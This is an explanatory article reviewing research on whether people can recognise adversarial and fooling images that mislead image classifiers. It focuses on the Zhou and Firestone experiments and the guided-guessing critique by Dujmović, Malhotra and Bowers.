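# Can people recognise adversarial images without being shown the possible labels?

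## Adversarial images and the ways of asking people what they see

An adversarial image is built to make a machine classifier give it a label that nobody would expect a person to give. For example, AlexNet, an influential image classifier, labels one round, orange-yellow blob a bagel. If a person is asked an open question about the blob, such as "What is this?", they might say an orange, a sunset, a smear of paint or nothing in particular. They could instead be given only two answers, as in "Is this a bagel or a pinwheel?" A viewer who sees no bagel still has a reason to choose "bagel", since bagels are roughly that colour.

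Psychologists disagree about how to interpret answers to the second sort of question. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people pick the machine's label more often than they would by chance, and took this as a sign that people and machines rely on some of the same image features. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed those data, ran new experiments and concluded that people were mostly making educated guesses.

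### How a classifier arrives at a label

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of learned filters. From here on, "network" means one of this kind unless another is named. AlexNet learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection, sorted into 1,000 classes. Given a new image, it computes a raw score for each of the 1,000 labels. A last step, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives shares that add up to 100%.

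Suppose the list held three labels, and the blob produced raw scores of 5 for "bagel", 2 for "pretzel" and 0 for "pinwheel" (the numbers are invented). The share for "bagel" is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e⁰) = 148.4 / (148.4 + 7.4 + 1) ≈ 94.6%,

with 4.7% left for "pretzel" and 0.6% for "pinwheel". Researchers call the share of the winning label the network's confidence in it.

The word "confidence" is a little misleading, because only the gaps between the scores count. Raw scores of −3, −6 and −8 have the same gaps and give the same 94.6%, even though all three are low. Confidence can also rise with no new evidence for the winning label. If the score for "pretzel" drops from 2 to 0 while "bagel" stays at 5, the share for "bagel" rises to 98.7%. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suspected that something like this happens in practice. They found that adversarial images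 of the blob's kind give many labels very low raw scores, which shrinks the total that softmax divides by.

The list also has no entry for "none of these". The shares have to add up to 100%, so some label always comes out on top, whatever the picture. Bendale and Boult call this closed-set recognition, and they proposed a replacement for softmax that also estimates the probability that an image belongs to no known class. An ordinary network could still spread its shares evenly across the labels when a picture is meaningless, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) say in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a good classifier should do so. On the three-label list, each label would get about 33%.

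They tested this with 10,000 images of pure random noise, which they fed to a network trained on handwritten digits. It gave some digit a share above 50% on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. When they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could in principle reject all ten, the error rate fell to 68%. The forced choice among labels therefore accounts for some of the trouble and leaves a good deal unexplained. (What the fixed list implies for comparisons with people is itself in dispute.)

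### How fooling images come about

The blob is one of the pictures that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced by artificial evolution for *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They called these pictures fooling images, meaning adversarial images that show no familiar object but that a network confidently classifies as one.

For each of the 1,000 labels, their procedure stores the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that label. At every step, the program picks a stored image at random, makes a random change to a copy and runs the copy through AlexNet. The copy replaces the stored image for any label on which it receives higher confidence. This repeats for thousands of generations. The program selects images only by the network's output, not by whether they look like a photograph, or like anything, to a person.

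The resulting images depend heavily on how the program stores them. Under *direct encoding* it stores every pixel separately, as three numbers for hue, saturation and brightness, so a 256 by 256 pixel image takes 196,608 numbers. All of them start as random noise. Each number at first has a 10% chance of changing when the program alters an image, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The results look like the static on an untuned television. They were also hard to evolve. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.59%, although for 45 labels the program found an image that scored 99% or more.

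Under *indirect encoding*, the program stores a formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, instead of storing the pixels themselves. Evolution alters the formula, so one change can affect the whole picture. A sine function in the formula makes the pattern repeat, and a bell curve makes it symmetrical from left to right. The resulting images have stripes, grids, rings and blobs of solid colour. After 5,000 generations, median confidence in them had reached 88.11%. For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real photographs as 60.3%, or 86.7% for only those it classified correctly.

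Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, because visitors to the website PicBreeder had done so with the same kind of formula. Those visitors chose by eye which images should breed, and both people and AlexNet could identify some of the results. When the network did the choosing, the images were less recognisable. An image needs only the features that distinguish one class from the other 999, and it can leave out the other features that objects in the class share. The image that AlexNet labels a starfish has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many images repeat one such element, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered AlexNet's confidence a little.

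The machine's label comes from one network, and other networks may label the same image differently. Nguyen and colleagues evolved 1,000 images using GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of them. Two networks of identical design, differing only in their random starting values, agreed on the labels of 64.4% of images on average. So when a person rejects AlexNet's label for a fooling image, other networks may also label it differently.

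This work is more than a decade old, but later classifiers have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran both procedures on ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network than AlexNet, and ViT-B/16, which uses a different design called a transformer. Indirect encoding with the original settings brought median confidence to 51.6% on ResNet-50 and 79.5% on ViT-B/16, and a longer search raised these to 81.8% and 92.4%. The transformer was especially easy to fool with static, reaching 95.1%, compared with 25.9% for AlexNet. They then tried a cruder method, starting with a black square, changing one random pixel at a time and keeping each change that raised the confidence. This brought confidence above 96% on all three classifiers while changing fewer than 4% of the pixels.

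Whether retraining helps is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new ImageNet network with an extra class for fooling images, and the median confidence it gave to newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues later added such a class too and found that it gave little protection in most cases, possibly because they retrained only the last layer. Their results settle the matter for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but they did not test systems that describe a picture in free text.

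### How perturbed images differ

To make a perturbed image, someone alters a picture of something real, either a photograph or a handwritten digit, until the network's classification changes. In the most famous example, the network classifies an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple recipe. For each pixel, calculus shows whether making it slightly lighter or slightly darker would increase the network's error on the correct label. One then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

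η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's learned settings and J the measure of error. The size of the step is ε, and η is the pattern to add to the image. In their ImageNet demonstration ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. The step works because the small changes to individual pixels add up. If a raw score were a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, the pattern would shift it by ε × m × n, and n is many thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like such sums for the same thing to happen.

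Other perturbations are easy to see. The ones that Zhou and Firestone collected include digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with odd textures. But the original object is still there in every case, so a person asked "What is this?" about the altered panda will correctly answer "a panda". A fooling image has no such correct answer, so it is a cleaner test of whether a person can find the machine's label in the picture, and most of the argument has been about images of this kind.

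Some images fall between the two kinds. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started with pictures that networks classified correctly and changed them heavily while keeping the label the same. The objects turned into coloured noise, but the networks still gave the original label with confidence close to 100%. These pictures begin as images of real things and end up very like fooling images.

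### What the 2015 paper claimed about people

Nguyen and colleagues made two statements about how people see their images, and later writers have tended to remember the first. In their abstract, they wrote that it is possible to produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that a network classifies with near certainty. In their discussion, they added that some of the evolved images are "recognizable as members of their target class once the class label is known", where the target class is the category the network assigns. Their examples include the baseball, chain-link fence, computer keyboard and bagel.

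The two statements are compatible. In the body of the paper, the researchers include a condition that the abstract omits, saying that a person *not given the class labels* would not assign these images to their target classes. They allow that a viewer who has heard the label might, in some cases, make out features of the class even in the static-like images. But their paper reports no experiment in which anyone looked at the fooling images and said what they saw, so both statements rest on the impressions of the researchers, who already knew the labels.

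### Ways of asking

In *free naming*, the viewer says what the image shows, with no list of answers. In a *forced choice*, the viewer must pick one answer from a list the experimenter supplies. The list contains the machine's label and one or more wrong answers, called *foils*. A two-way choice has one foil, a four-way choice has three, and a 48-way choice has 47.

A question can sound like free naming even when the task is a forced choice. In one of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone dropped all mention of a machine and asked "What is this?", but participants answered by choosing among 48 labels on the screen.

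Every forced choice has a *chance level*, the agreement with the machine expected from someone who answers without looking. It is 50% in a two-way choice, 25% in a four-way choice and about 2.1% in a 48-way choice. Free naming has no comparable figure, because nobody can count the names a viewer might give. Beating chance shows that the viewer got some useful information from the picture, though possibly very little. For the blob, colour alone favours "bagel" over "pinwheel", as Zhou and Firestone point out. Colour helps much less in choosing between "bagel" and "pretzel", AlexNet's second-ranked label for the image. A foil like "pretzel", which shares visible features with the image, is a *competitive foil*.

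A forced choice also hides the viewers who recognise nothing in the image, since they must still choose an answer. Borji's task addresses this by adding a "cannot tell" button to the list. Only five people have taken part in his pilot so far, so its results are weak evidence.

These tasks draw on different abilities. Naming the target class unaided is the hardest. If the name comes quickly because the picture matches a kind of object the viewer already knows, this is *spontaneous recognition*, which people do all the time with real objects. Choosing the machine's label from a list is easier, because a viewer can either recognise the object or rule out the labels that fit worst, and the score is the same either way. Seeing the likeness after being told the label is easier still. A viewer who is told "bagel" may look back at the blob and find that it looks a bit like one, but that viewer has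 had no chance to be wrong and might have agreed just as readily with "pretzel".

Someone who can name an image unaided can normally also choose its label from a list and see the likeness once told the label, but success at either of these is no evidence that a person can name the image unaided. Nguyen and colleagues denied that people could name fooling images unaided, but granted that people could see the likeness in some of them once told. They made no claim about choosing from a list, which is the ability Zhou and Firestone set out to measure.

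## The case that people can decipher adversarial images

Researchers often repeated the 2015 phrase "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but hardly anyone had shown such images to people and recorded their answers. Zhou and Firestone set out to do so. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they had noticed that some of the images make sense once the viewer knows the label. They reasoned that if people could work out the label themselves, human and machine classification might overlap more than it first appears.

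### The "machine theory of mind" task

Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone else thinks or knows "theory of mind". Zhou and Firestone applied the idea to a classifier. They told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and tells us what they are, and that sometimes "gives surprising answers". Participants saw pictures that had led to surprising answers and had to guess what the machine had said.

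A person can guess someone else's mistake without making it themselves, as when a parent guesses that a small child will call a fox a dog. So participants could choose "bagel" for the orange-yellow blob without seeing a bagel there.

All the participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Zhou and Firestone recruited a separate group of 200 for each experiment except the last, which had 400. They excluded anyone who quit early or whose median response time was under a second, since people who answered that fast were probably clicking without looking. This left 1,595 of the 1,800, and every pattern in the results also held without the exclusions.

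Nobody had designed the images with human vision in mind. Earlier work had produced adversarial images that mislead people in brief displays, but those researchers had built a model of the human retina into the procedure. The images in these experiments only had to fool a machine, which in Zhou and Firestone's view stacked the deck against finding any agreement. For the fooling images, they also used the ones that Nguyen and colleagues had displayed in their 2015 paper, so they did not pick out easy cases themselves. (The displayed images may still be unusual among the thousands that the evolutionary program produced.)

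### The eight experiments

The table below gives two measures of agreement between people and machine. "People above chance" is the share of participants who chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict, by any margin. "Mean agreement" is the average share of trials on which people chose the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone reported mean agreement only for Experiment 1. The other mean agreement values come from the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues, who think mean agreement is the better measure of how far people and machines agree.

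| Experiment | Images | Options on each trial | People analysed | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 fooling images with patterns or shapes | Machine's label or a random label from the set | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | Same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% | 61.59% | 50% |
| 3a | Same 48 | All 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10.12% | 2.08% |
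| 3b | Same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% | 9.96% | 2.08% |
| 4 | 8 fooling images like television static | One label, to match to one of the 8 images | 167 | 81% | 100% | 28.97% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 100 perturbed handwritten digits | The 9 other digits | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11.11% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noisy patch in a corner | Machine's label or a random label from the set | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73.49% | 50% |
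| 7 | 106 computer-rendered objects with altered textures (53 per person) | Machine's label or a random label from the set | 368 | 83% | 78% | 59.55% | 50% |

In Experiment 1, which has the simplest design, each participant saw all 48 fooling images, one at a time, and chose between AlexNet's label and a label from one of the other 47 images. On average they chose AlexNet's label for about 36 images, compared with the 24 expected by chance. For 45 of the 48 images, more people chose AlexNet's label than the alternative. Zhou and Firestone took this as a first sign that people can broadly identify the features AlexNet uses to classify these images.

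They also worried that participants might have matched colours and nothing more, and they designed Experiment 2 to find out.

### The machine's first choice against its second

For each image, Zhou and Firestone used AlexNet's second-ranked label as the foil. For the blob, people had to choose between "bagel" and "pretzel", so colour was little help.

People still leaned towards AlexNet's first choice. The effect held for 91% of participants and 71% of images, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate the winning label from its close competitors. They also saw the fall in agreement as a sign that people and networks rank labels in similar ways, because the network's second choice should then seem fairly plausible to people and be harder to reject than a random label. The share of images with above-chance agreement fell from 94% when the alternative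 was a random label to 71% when it was the network's second choice.

With the harder foils, mean agreement fell from 74% to about 62%, or from roughly 36 images out of 48 to 30. Blind guessing gives 24, so a little under half of the original advantage over chance remained. That remaining advantage is the paper's best evidence that people were using more than a crude match of colour, but it is good evidence only if people also see AlexNet's second choice as a close competitor, which the critics dispute. The fall in agreement is weaker evidence that people and AlexNet rank the labels similarly, because it would also occur if AlexNet's first two choices merely tended to share a colour or an outline.

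### Forty-eight labels and "What is this?"

AlexNet chooses among 1,000 labels, so choosing between two is much easier than the network's task. Asking people to read 1,000 labels for each picture was impractical, so in Experiment 3a Zhou and Firestone showed all 48 labels from the set instead. On average, participants chose the machine's label for about five of the 48 images, which is a low score but higher than the one expected from guessing.

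In a second analysis, Zhou and Firestone checked whether the machine's label was among people's most popular answers, even if it wasn't the top one. For each image, they ranked the 48 labels by how many people had chosen them. The machine's label was in the top five for 63% of the images, compared with the 10.4% expected by chance.

Firestone later argued that people should not be expected to score highly on this task. He reviewed the 2020 paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published the reviews. In comments that are evidently his (the writer calls the 2019 authors "us"), he says the task was meant to be taxing. Participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read all 48 labels. If he is right, the 10% understates how well people can match these images to labels, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

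The agreement also varied from image to image. The chain-link fence, the spotlight and the monarch butterfly were among the images that people matched best. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that reworked the public data, argues that these images really do look like their labels. Such images raise the average but provide little evidence about the stranger ones.

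Experiment 3b kept the images and the 48 labels but changed the question. In earlier experiments, participants guessed a machine's answer, whereas a network classifies the picture itself. Zhou and Firestone therefore did not mention the machine. They asked "What is this?" and added, "If you had to pick a label for it, what would you pick?" Mean agreement was 9.96%, almost the same as the 10.12% in Experiment 3a. They concluded that the earlier results did not depend on asking participants to think like a machine.

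That conclusion seems right, and it strengthens the case. If people had scored well only when told to imagine a machine's mistakes, the results might have reflected their reasoning about machines and little about how the pictures look. But Experiment 3b was still a forced choice, and the wording "if you had to pick" encouraged people to answer even if they thought none of the labels fitted.

### Static, digits and altered objects

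The first 48 images have distinct features, such as the red stitching on the "baseball", but the eight used in Experiment 4 look like television static. Participants in this experiment had to pick the image that best matched a label, rather than the label that best matched an image. All eight images stayed in view, and each trial showed one label, such as "robin", beside five photographs of robins. Participants picked the image that the network gives that label on 29% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. For six of the eight images, the label that people most often matched to the image was also the network's.

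This result is surprising because the pictures seem to contain nothing. Zhou and Firestone say one reason may be that a very close look reveals a small "object" in each image, often near the centre. They also found that participants did better on later trials (the correlation between trial number and accuracy was 0.79), and they suggest that people could learn to read such images with training. The reanalysis in the 2019 blog post gives a more mundane explanation for the improvement. Each of the eight images had one matching label, so participants could rule out images they had already used.

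Zhou and Firestone add an argument about confidence. A network seems far surer of its answers than a crowd that agrees with it 29% of the time, but the network's figure has been through softmax, which exaggerates differences between scores. They suggest treating people's answers as votes and applying softmax to those. Suppose that 48 of 167 people match an image to "robin" and 17 match it to each of the seven other labels (the numbers are invented). "Robin" has 29% of the votes, but its share after softmax is

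e⁴⁸ / (e⁴⁸ + 7 × e¹⁷) ≈ 100%.

So high confidence does not by itself show that the picture was clearer to the network than to people. However, the calculation depends heavily on the units. Using shares of the vote (0.287 and 0.102) instead of vote counts gives "robin" about 15%. The example shows that confidence and human agreement are on different scales, but it gives no way to convert one into the other.

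The other three experiments used perturbed images. Experiment 5 used handwritten digits that LeNet, an early digit-reading network, had misclassified after an attacker changed some of the pixels. Participants knew what each digit looked like, and had to choose which of the other nine digits the machine had classified it as. Mean agreement with the machine was 16%, less than five percentage points above chance. According to the blog's reanalysis, many of the answers were "8" regardless of the machine's label, so this experiment gives little evidence that people can decipher adversarial images.

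Experiment 6 produced much higher agreement. It used photographs altered by an attack called LaVAN, which can change a network's answer by altering as few as 2% of the pixels, all near the border of the picture. With a noisy patch in the corner, a subway train becomes a "milk can" and a daisy becomes a "jaguar". People chose the machine's label on 73% of trials, and agreement was above chance for all 22 images. But the LaVAN paper had already noted that the patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target class. Where a patch resembles a tiny milk can, choosing "milk can" is easy, although it does support the claim that the network responds to features that people can see too.

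In Experiment 7, participants saw three views of a rendered object whose surface texture misled a network from several angles, such as an orange that the network classified as a power drill. The object's original shape was still obvious, and the clue to the network's label was in vague markings on the surface. Participants chose the network's label more often than chance, but mean agreement was only about 60% in a two-way choice.

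Experiment 4 showed participants five photographs of the class it named, and Experiments 6 and 7 showed five of each of the two classes on offer. Zhou and Firestone took the photographs from ImageNet, the collection the networks had learned from. The photographs make the task fairer to people who aren't sure what a milk can looks like, but they also let participants match colours or textures between pictures without thinking of any object. Agreement in these three experiments therefore shows less about what people would find in the image if they were given only a word.

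### What Zhou and Firestone concluded

Zhou and Firestone mainly conclude that people's intuitions are a "more reliable" guide to how machines classify images, correctly or not, than researchers had usually supposed. They had written "far more reliable" in a December 2018 draft but dropped "far" before publication. They also conclude that there is some meaningful similarity between the image features that people and machines prioritise, "or can prioritize", when they label an image. That qualification allows that people may ignore these features in everyday life and use them only when a task requires it. Zhou and Firestone do not claim that networks see as people do, and they add that there may be other reasons to doubt the similarity.

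In his review, Firestone described the aim even more narrowly, saying he and Zhou had wanted to show that fooling images are not, as a rule, "totally unrecognizable". That only requires people to agree with the machine reliably more often than chance, even if they don't agree often. Firestone also quoted a letter in which Nguyen, the 2015 paper's first author, granted that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

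Mean agreement was above chance in all eight experiments, which supports this modest claim. Dujmović and colleagues accept that result, but reply that the 2015 paper said only that it is *possible* to produce totally unrecognisable images, which can be true even if people decipher many others. They also point out that the 2019 paper uses bolder language than Firestone's summary of it, such as "surprisingly universal agreement" for the 98% of participants above chance in Experiment 1. A reader can accept the modest claim and still doubt that people and networks agree for similar reasons.

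### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone did not expect people to decipher every adversarial image. They doubted, for example, that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. But they thought such images were less useful for understanding how people and machines classify objects. The changes are often too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it, so people may miss them because of the limits of their eyes and screens. A small rotation or rescaling also usually restores the correct classification.

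These points lead to a general prediction, which they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It has three conditions:

- the attack produces noise that a physical sensor, such as the human eye, can detect;
- the adversarial image is robust and transferable, meaning that it still works after changes such as rotation and also fools other networks;
- the system under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

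When all three conditions hold, the conjecture predicts that the attack will *tend* to produce images that people judge to resemble their target class. The draft required only that the noise be "visible", while the published version ties visibility to a physical sensor.

The first condition excludes changes that nobody could see, and the second excludes tricks that exploit a quirk of one network or one exact arrangement of pixels. Zhou and Firestone do not explain the third, but presumably a network that recognises objects poorly could be relying on features that have little to do with the objects. If an image fools several accurate networks and still does so when turned or resized, the simplest explanation may be that it has some features of the target class. Zhou and Firestone suspect this is true of one attack they did not test, in which a small, colourful sticker that looks quite like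 a toaster makes networks answer "toaster" when it is placed beside a banana.

People's success with the 48 images is compatible with the conjecture, but the eight experiments did not test it directly. Zhou and Firestone did not vary the three conditions to see whether agreement changed with them. The fooling images also may not meet the second condition, since AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to only about a fifth of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved on GoogLeNet. The critics later ran a better test, using images that many networks classify in the same way.

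The word "tend" also leaves room for exceptions. For three images in Experiment 1, people chose a random label over the machine's. Zhou and Firestone consider these images closer to the ideal of an adversarial image, and say they could not have predicted which images people would decipher. They leave open whether an attacker could refine a method to produce only undecipherable images. For now, they recommend that anyone who wants truly adversarial images first show the candidates to people.

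### What they conceded about recognition

Zhou and Firestone expected that people mostly could not recognise these images without a list of labels. They think it unlikely that their participants "truly recognized most of the adversarial images", meaning spontaneously, or that people could easily find the target class "without at least some idea of the relevant label options". None of their eight experiments used free naming, so these were judgements about what people would do. They give three reasons why the results still matter.

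Labels and context also help people identify ordinary things, especially when a picture is ambiguous or degraded. Someone who has just heard the word "stapler" can more easily identify a blurred shape on a desk, and we would still say that this person identified the stapler. Zhou and Firestone therefore think it natural that labels and example photographs should help with adversarial images. This is a fair defence of using labels, but it does not show how much of the likeness people would have noticed without them.

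Another reason is that people who meet an adversarial image in the real world may already know roughly what the options are. A driver who sees odd marks on the number of a speed limit sign, and suspects tampering, has only a few other numbers to consider. Zhou and Firestone compare this to Experiment 5, which used perturbed digits. But people came closest to chance in that experiment, which weakens the argument, since a driver who relied on the same ability would usually guess wrong.

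Finally, Zhou and Firestone argue that the distinction psychologists make between fast, effortless recognition and slow, deliberate reasoning cannot be applied inside a network of this kind. The network therefore may not recognise the blob either, and may only be choosing the most suitable label from its list, as the participants did. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud. A person can say that the cloud looks *like* a dog without thinking that it looks to *be* one, but a network that has to label every picture cannot make that distinction.

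## The case that people are making guided guesses

Dujmović and colleagues accept that people choose the machine's label more often than chance predicts, but they attribute this to guided guessing. In their view, someone looking at a fooling image notices a colour, a curve or a repeated shape, rules out the labels that don't go with it, and picks from the rest. Guessing this way can beat chance comfortably even when nothing in the picture looks like the object the machine names. They first reanalysed the 2019 data image by image, then ran five experiments to see whether people would agree with the machine less often when the usual clues stopped helping. Firestone objected to much of this in his review of their paper, and they answered him point by point.

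### Which images people agreed on

In the task with 48 labels, people chose the machine's label on about 10% of trials, but a few images accounted for much of that. Dujmović and colleagues report in an appendix that in the "What is this?" version, most people chose the machine's label for only one image, the chain-link fence. They argue that this image hardly counts as adversarial, because it shows a chain-link fence.

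Other images have features that suit the machine's label but suit many other labels too. The image labelled "computer keyboard", for instance, has repeating rectangles. People often matched images of this kind to the machine's label at above-chance rates, but chose some other label more often. The critics think viewers beat chance by elimination. Someone looking at the image that the network labels a projector can dismiss "monarch butterfly" without any idea that the answer is "projector". A viewer could easily score 10% this way by discarding 38 of the 48 labels and picking blindly from the remaining ten, provided the machine's label was always among those ten.

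For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

The critics also found that, for most images, people scattered their answers thinly over many labels. Only eight images had a clear peak at the machine's label, and a few had a similar peak at a different label. When people guessed the machine's answer, its label was the most popular choice for 12 of the 48 images and ranked ninth on average. When they answered "What is this?", the machine's label was the most popular choice for ten images and ranked tenth on average.

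Ninth place is well above chance, since a label unrelated to the picture would rank about 24th or 25th on average. It also fits Zhou and Firestone's finding that the machine's label was among people's top five choices for 63% of images (30 of 48). But together the two figures support the critics. For the average over all 48 images to be ninth, the labels for the other 18 must rank roughly 20th on average, which is not much better than an unrelated label.

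Firestone objected to the count of 21 images. Only nine had agreement numerically below chance, and the rest were apparently above chance, but not significantly. The other 27 of the 48 images showed significant agreement, so he thought it misleading to say that a "subset" of images drove the result. When people had only two labels to choose from, 41 of the 48 images showed significant agreement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that 27 out of 48 is a subset, and that they had reported the numbers. They had concentrated on the 48-label task because it had the most impressive results and its conditions were closest to the network's.

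Firestone is right that most images carried some information about the machine's label. But with 48 labels, an image counts as significantly above chance even if only about 5% of people choose that label, so the result is compatible with a lot of guessing.

### The five experiments

Dujmović and colleagues recruited 200 people online for each experiment. In the table, "patterned" images are the ones with stripes, grids and blobs that Nguyen and colleagues produced by indirect encoding.

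| Experiment | Images | Options on each trial | Mean agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random foils | 10 patterned fooling images | Machine's label and 3 random labels | 49.8% | 25% |
| 1, competitive foils | Same 10 | Machine's label and 3 labels that share features with the image | 28.5% | 25% |
| 2, best images | 10 that people judged most like their class | Machine's label and 3 random labels | Above chance | 25% |
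| 2, worst images | 10 that people judged least like their class | Machine's label and 3 random labels | Below chance | 25% |
| 3, objects | 10 patterned and 10 static | 10 object labels | About 26% | 10% |
| 3, digits, patterned | 10 | 10 digits | 13.53% | 10% |
| 3, digits, static | 10 | 10 digits | 10.43% | 10% |
| 4 | New static images | 3 images, to match to one label | At chance | 33.3% |
| 5, random foils | 20 that fool at least 9 of 10 networks | Machine's label and 3 random labels | Above chance | 25% |
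| 5, competitive foils | Same 20 | Machine's label and 3 labels that share features with the image | Slightly below chance | 25% |

### Foils that fit the picture

One of the images in Experiment 1 contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network classifies it as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. If the random foils are "baseball", "penguin" and "computer keyboard", a viewer who notices only the orange curve may think of lava and choose "volcano", because none of the other three glows. The critics instead used "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as foils. All three can also go with a glowing orange curve, so the clue no longer favours any answer and the viewer has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

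If the picture looked like a volcano to people, changing the foils would hardly matter, because nobody would mistake a photograph of an erupting volcano for a table lamp. The change doesn't affect the network's answer, since the network already had all 1,000 labels available when it gave "volcano" over 99%. The other 999 labels, including "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", share less than 1%.

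People agreed with the machine much less often when the foils were competitive. Average agreement across the ten images was 49.8% for the 100 people who saw random foils and 28.5% for the 100 who saw competitive ones. Blind guessing would give 25%, so about six-sevenths of the advantage over chance disappeared with competitive foils. An earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), reported the same average and spread for the competitive condition, so the two papers almost certainly describe one test.

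Zhou and Firestone had tried something similar by using the network's second choice as the foil, and nearly half of the advantage remained. The critics think that foil was too easy. They argue that when a network is over 99% confident in one label, there is no reason to expect its second choice to be the one people find most tempting. The second choice can still be a good foil, though, since "pretzel" suits the orange-yellow blob quite well. Foils picked by eye removed much more of the advantage, which is stronger evidence for the critics' view, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of images and options.

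Firestone called the choice of foils "almost a form of 'double-dipping'", because the researchers, who have human visual systems themselves, could see which labels fitted each image best and then found that other people agreed with them. He added that agreement was still significantly above chance, and that he and Zhou had never claimed people would rank the machine's label first among all 1,000. He thought their second-choice experiment had already shown that harder foils reduce agreement.

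Dujmović and colleagues conceded that double-dipping was a danger here. They had tried to limit it by avoiding foils related in meaning to the machine's label, so the "baseball" image came with "parallel bars" and not "basketball". Firestone suspected that leaving out "basketball" had helped their case, because people would rarely confuse the two balls by sight. Dujmović and colleagues replied that they had left out such labels to avoid biasing the test in their own favour. They had also drawn the ten images at random, apart from checking for any that plainly showed their class, like the chain-link fence. Nine of the ten had above-chance agreement in the 2019 data. They claim only that agreement drops considerably when the foils are not random, not that it would be near chance with all 1,000 labels.

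That drop is enough to support their main point. The 28.5% suggests that people do see a little that is relevant in the images, but whatever they see in the orange curve is rarely enough to identify a volcano.

### Another image of the same class

People and networks may share an idea of certain classes, such as tile roofs, and disagree about others. If so, the critics reasoned, people should do about equally well with any fooling image for a shared class. They tested this with images from Nguyen and colleagues, who had evolved five for each class. For each of ten classes, 100 people picked the image that looked most like the class and the one that looked least like it. A new group of 100 then labelled the ten best images, and another labelled the ten worst. For both groups, the wrong labels on offer were chosen at random.

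Agreement was far above chance for the best images and significantly below it for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. In their reply to Firestone, the critics give the example of two "tile roof" images. With random foils, agreement was 75% for one and about 17% for the other. A score below chance suggests that something in the picture led people towards one of the random labels, rather than leaving them to guess blindly.

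Firestone reviewed an earlier version of this experiment, in which the researchers had picked the best and worst images themselves. He thought the result unsurprising, because he and Zhou had already said that attacks might produce some images that people can decipher and some that they cannot. In his view, deliberately picking hard cases could not show what attacks tend to produce, which was the point at issue. He also pointed out that people's average performance across the best and worst images was still above chance.

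After the reviews, Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with images chosen by the separate group of 100 and got the same pattern. Agreement on a class clearly depends on which image is used, and they replied that this was the question they wanted to answer, not whose selection of images was fairer.

An experiment that uses only the extremes cannot measure what share of fooling images people can match to their labels. But if the network is over 99% confident that a picture shows a tile roof, and people would sooner call it something else, it is hard to argue that the network has the same concept of a tile roof as people do. The network may still use some of the evidence people would use, along with other evidence they wouldn't.

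### Images made to fool a digit reader

Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The critics thought these images looked completely uninterpretable. In Experiment 3, 198 people (after two exclusions) labelled patterned and static digit images, along with both kinds of object image.

Agreement was about 26% for the object images, 13.53% for the patterned digit images and 10.43% for the static ones. Chance was 10% in each case, and the static result was indistinguishable from it. Agreement also varied widely within each set. In a version of this experiment that Dujmović and colleagues reported in 2019, it ranged from 5% to 59% across individual patterned object images. People in that version also rated their confidence, and their ratings were far below the network's 99.6%, as one would expect from people who knew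 they were guessing. However, a person's rating and a softmax share do not measure quite the same thing.

Firestone pointed to the 13.53%, which is significantly above chance, and argued that people had deciphered even images that the researchers thought hopeless. He also noted that scientists don't usually claim that digit-reading networks resemble human vision in the way that ImageNet networks might.

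Dujmović and colleagues replied that people favoured certain answers, choosing "0" on 16.8% of trials and "1" on 14.26%. Once they allowed for this preference, agreement on 16 of the 20 digit images was 10.2%. But a fixed preference cannot by itself raise the overall average, because each set had one image per digit and someone who always answered "0" would score exactly 10%. Their other reply, that statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, is more convincing. Agreement of 13.53% is about a third of an image more per ten than chance would give.

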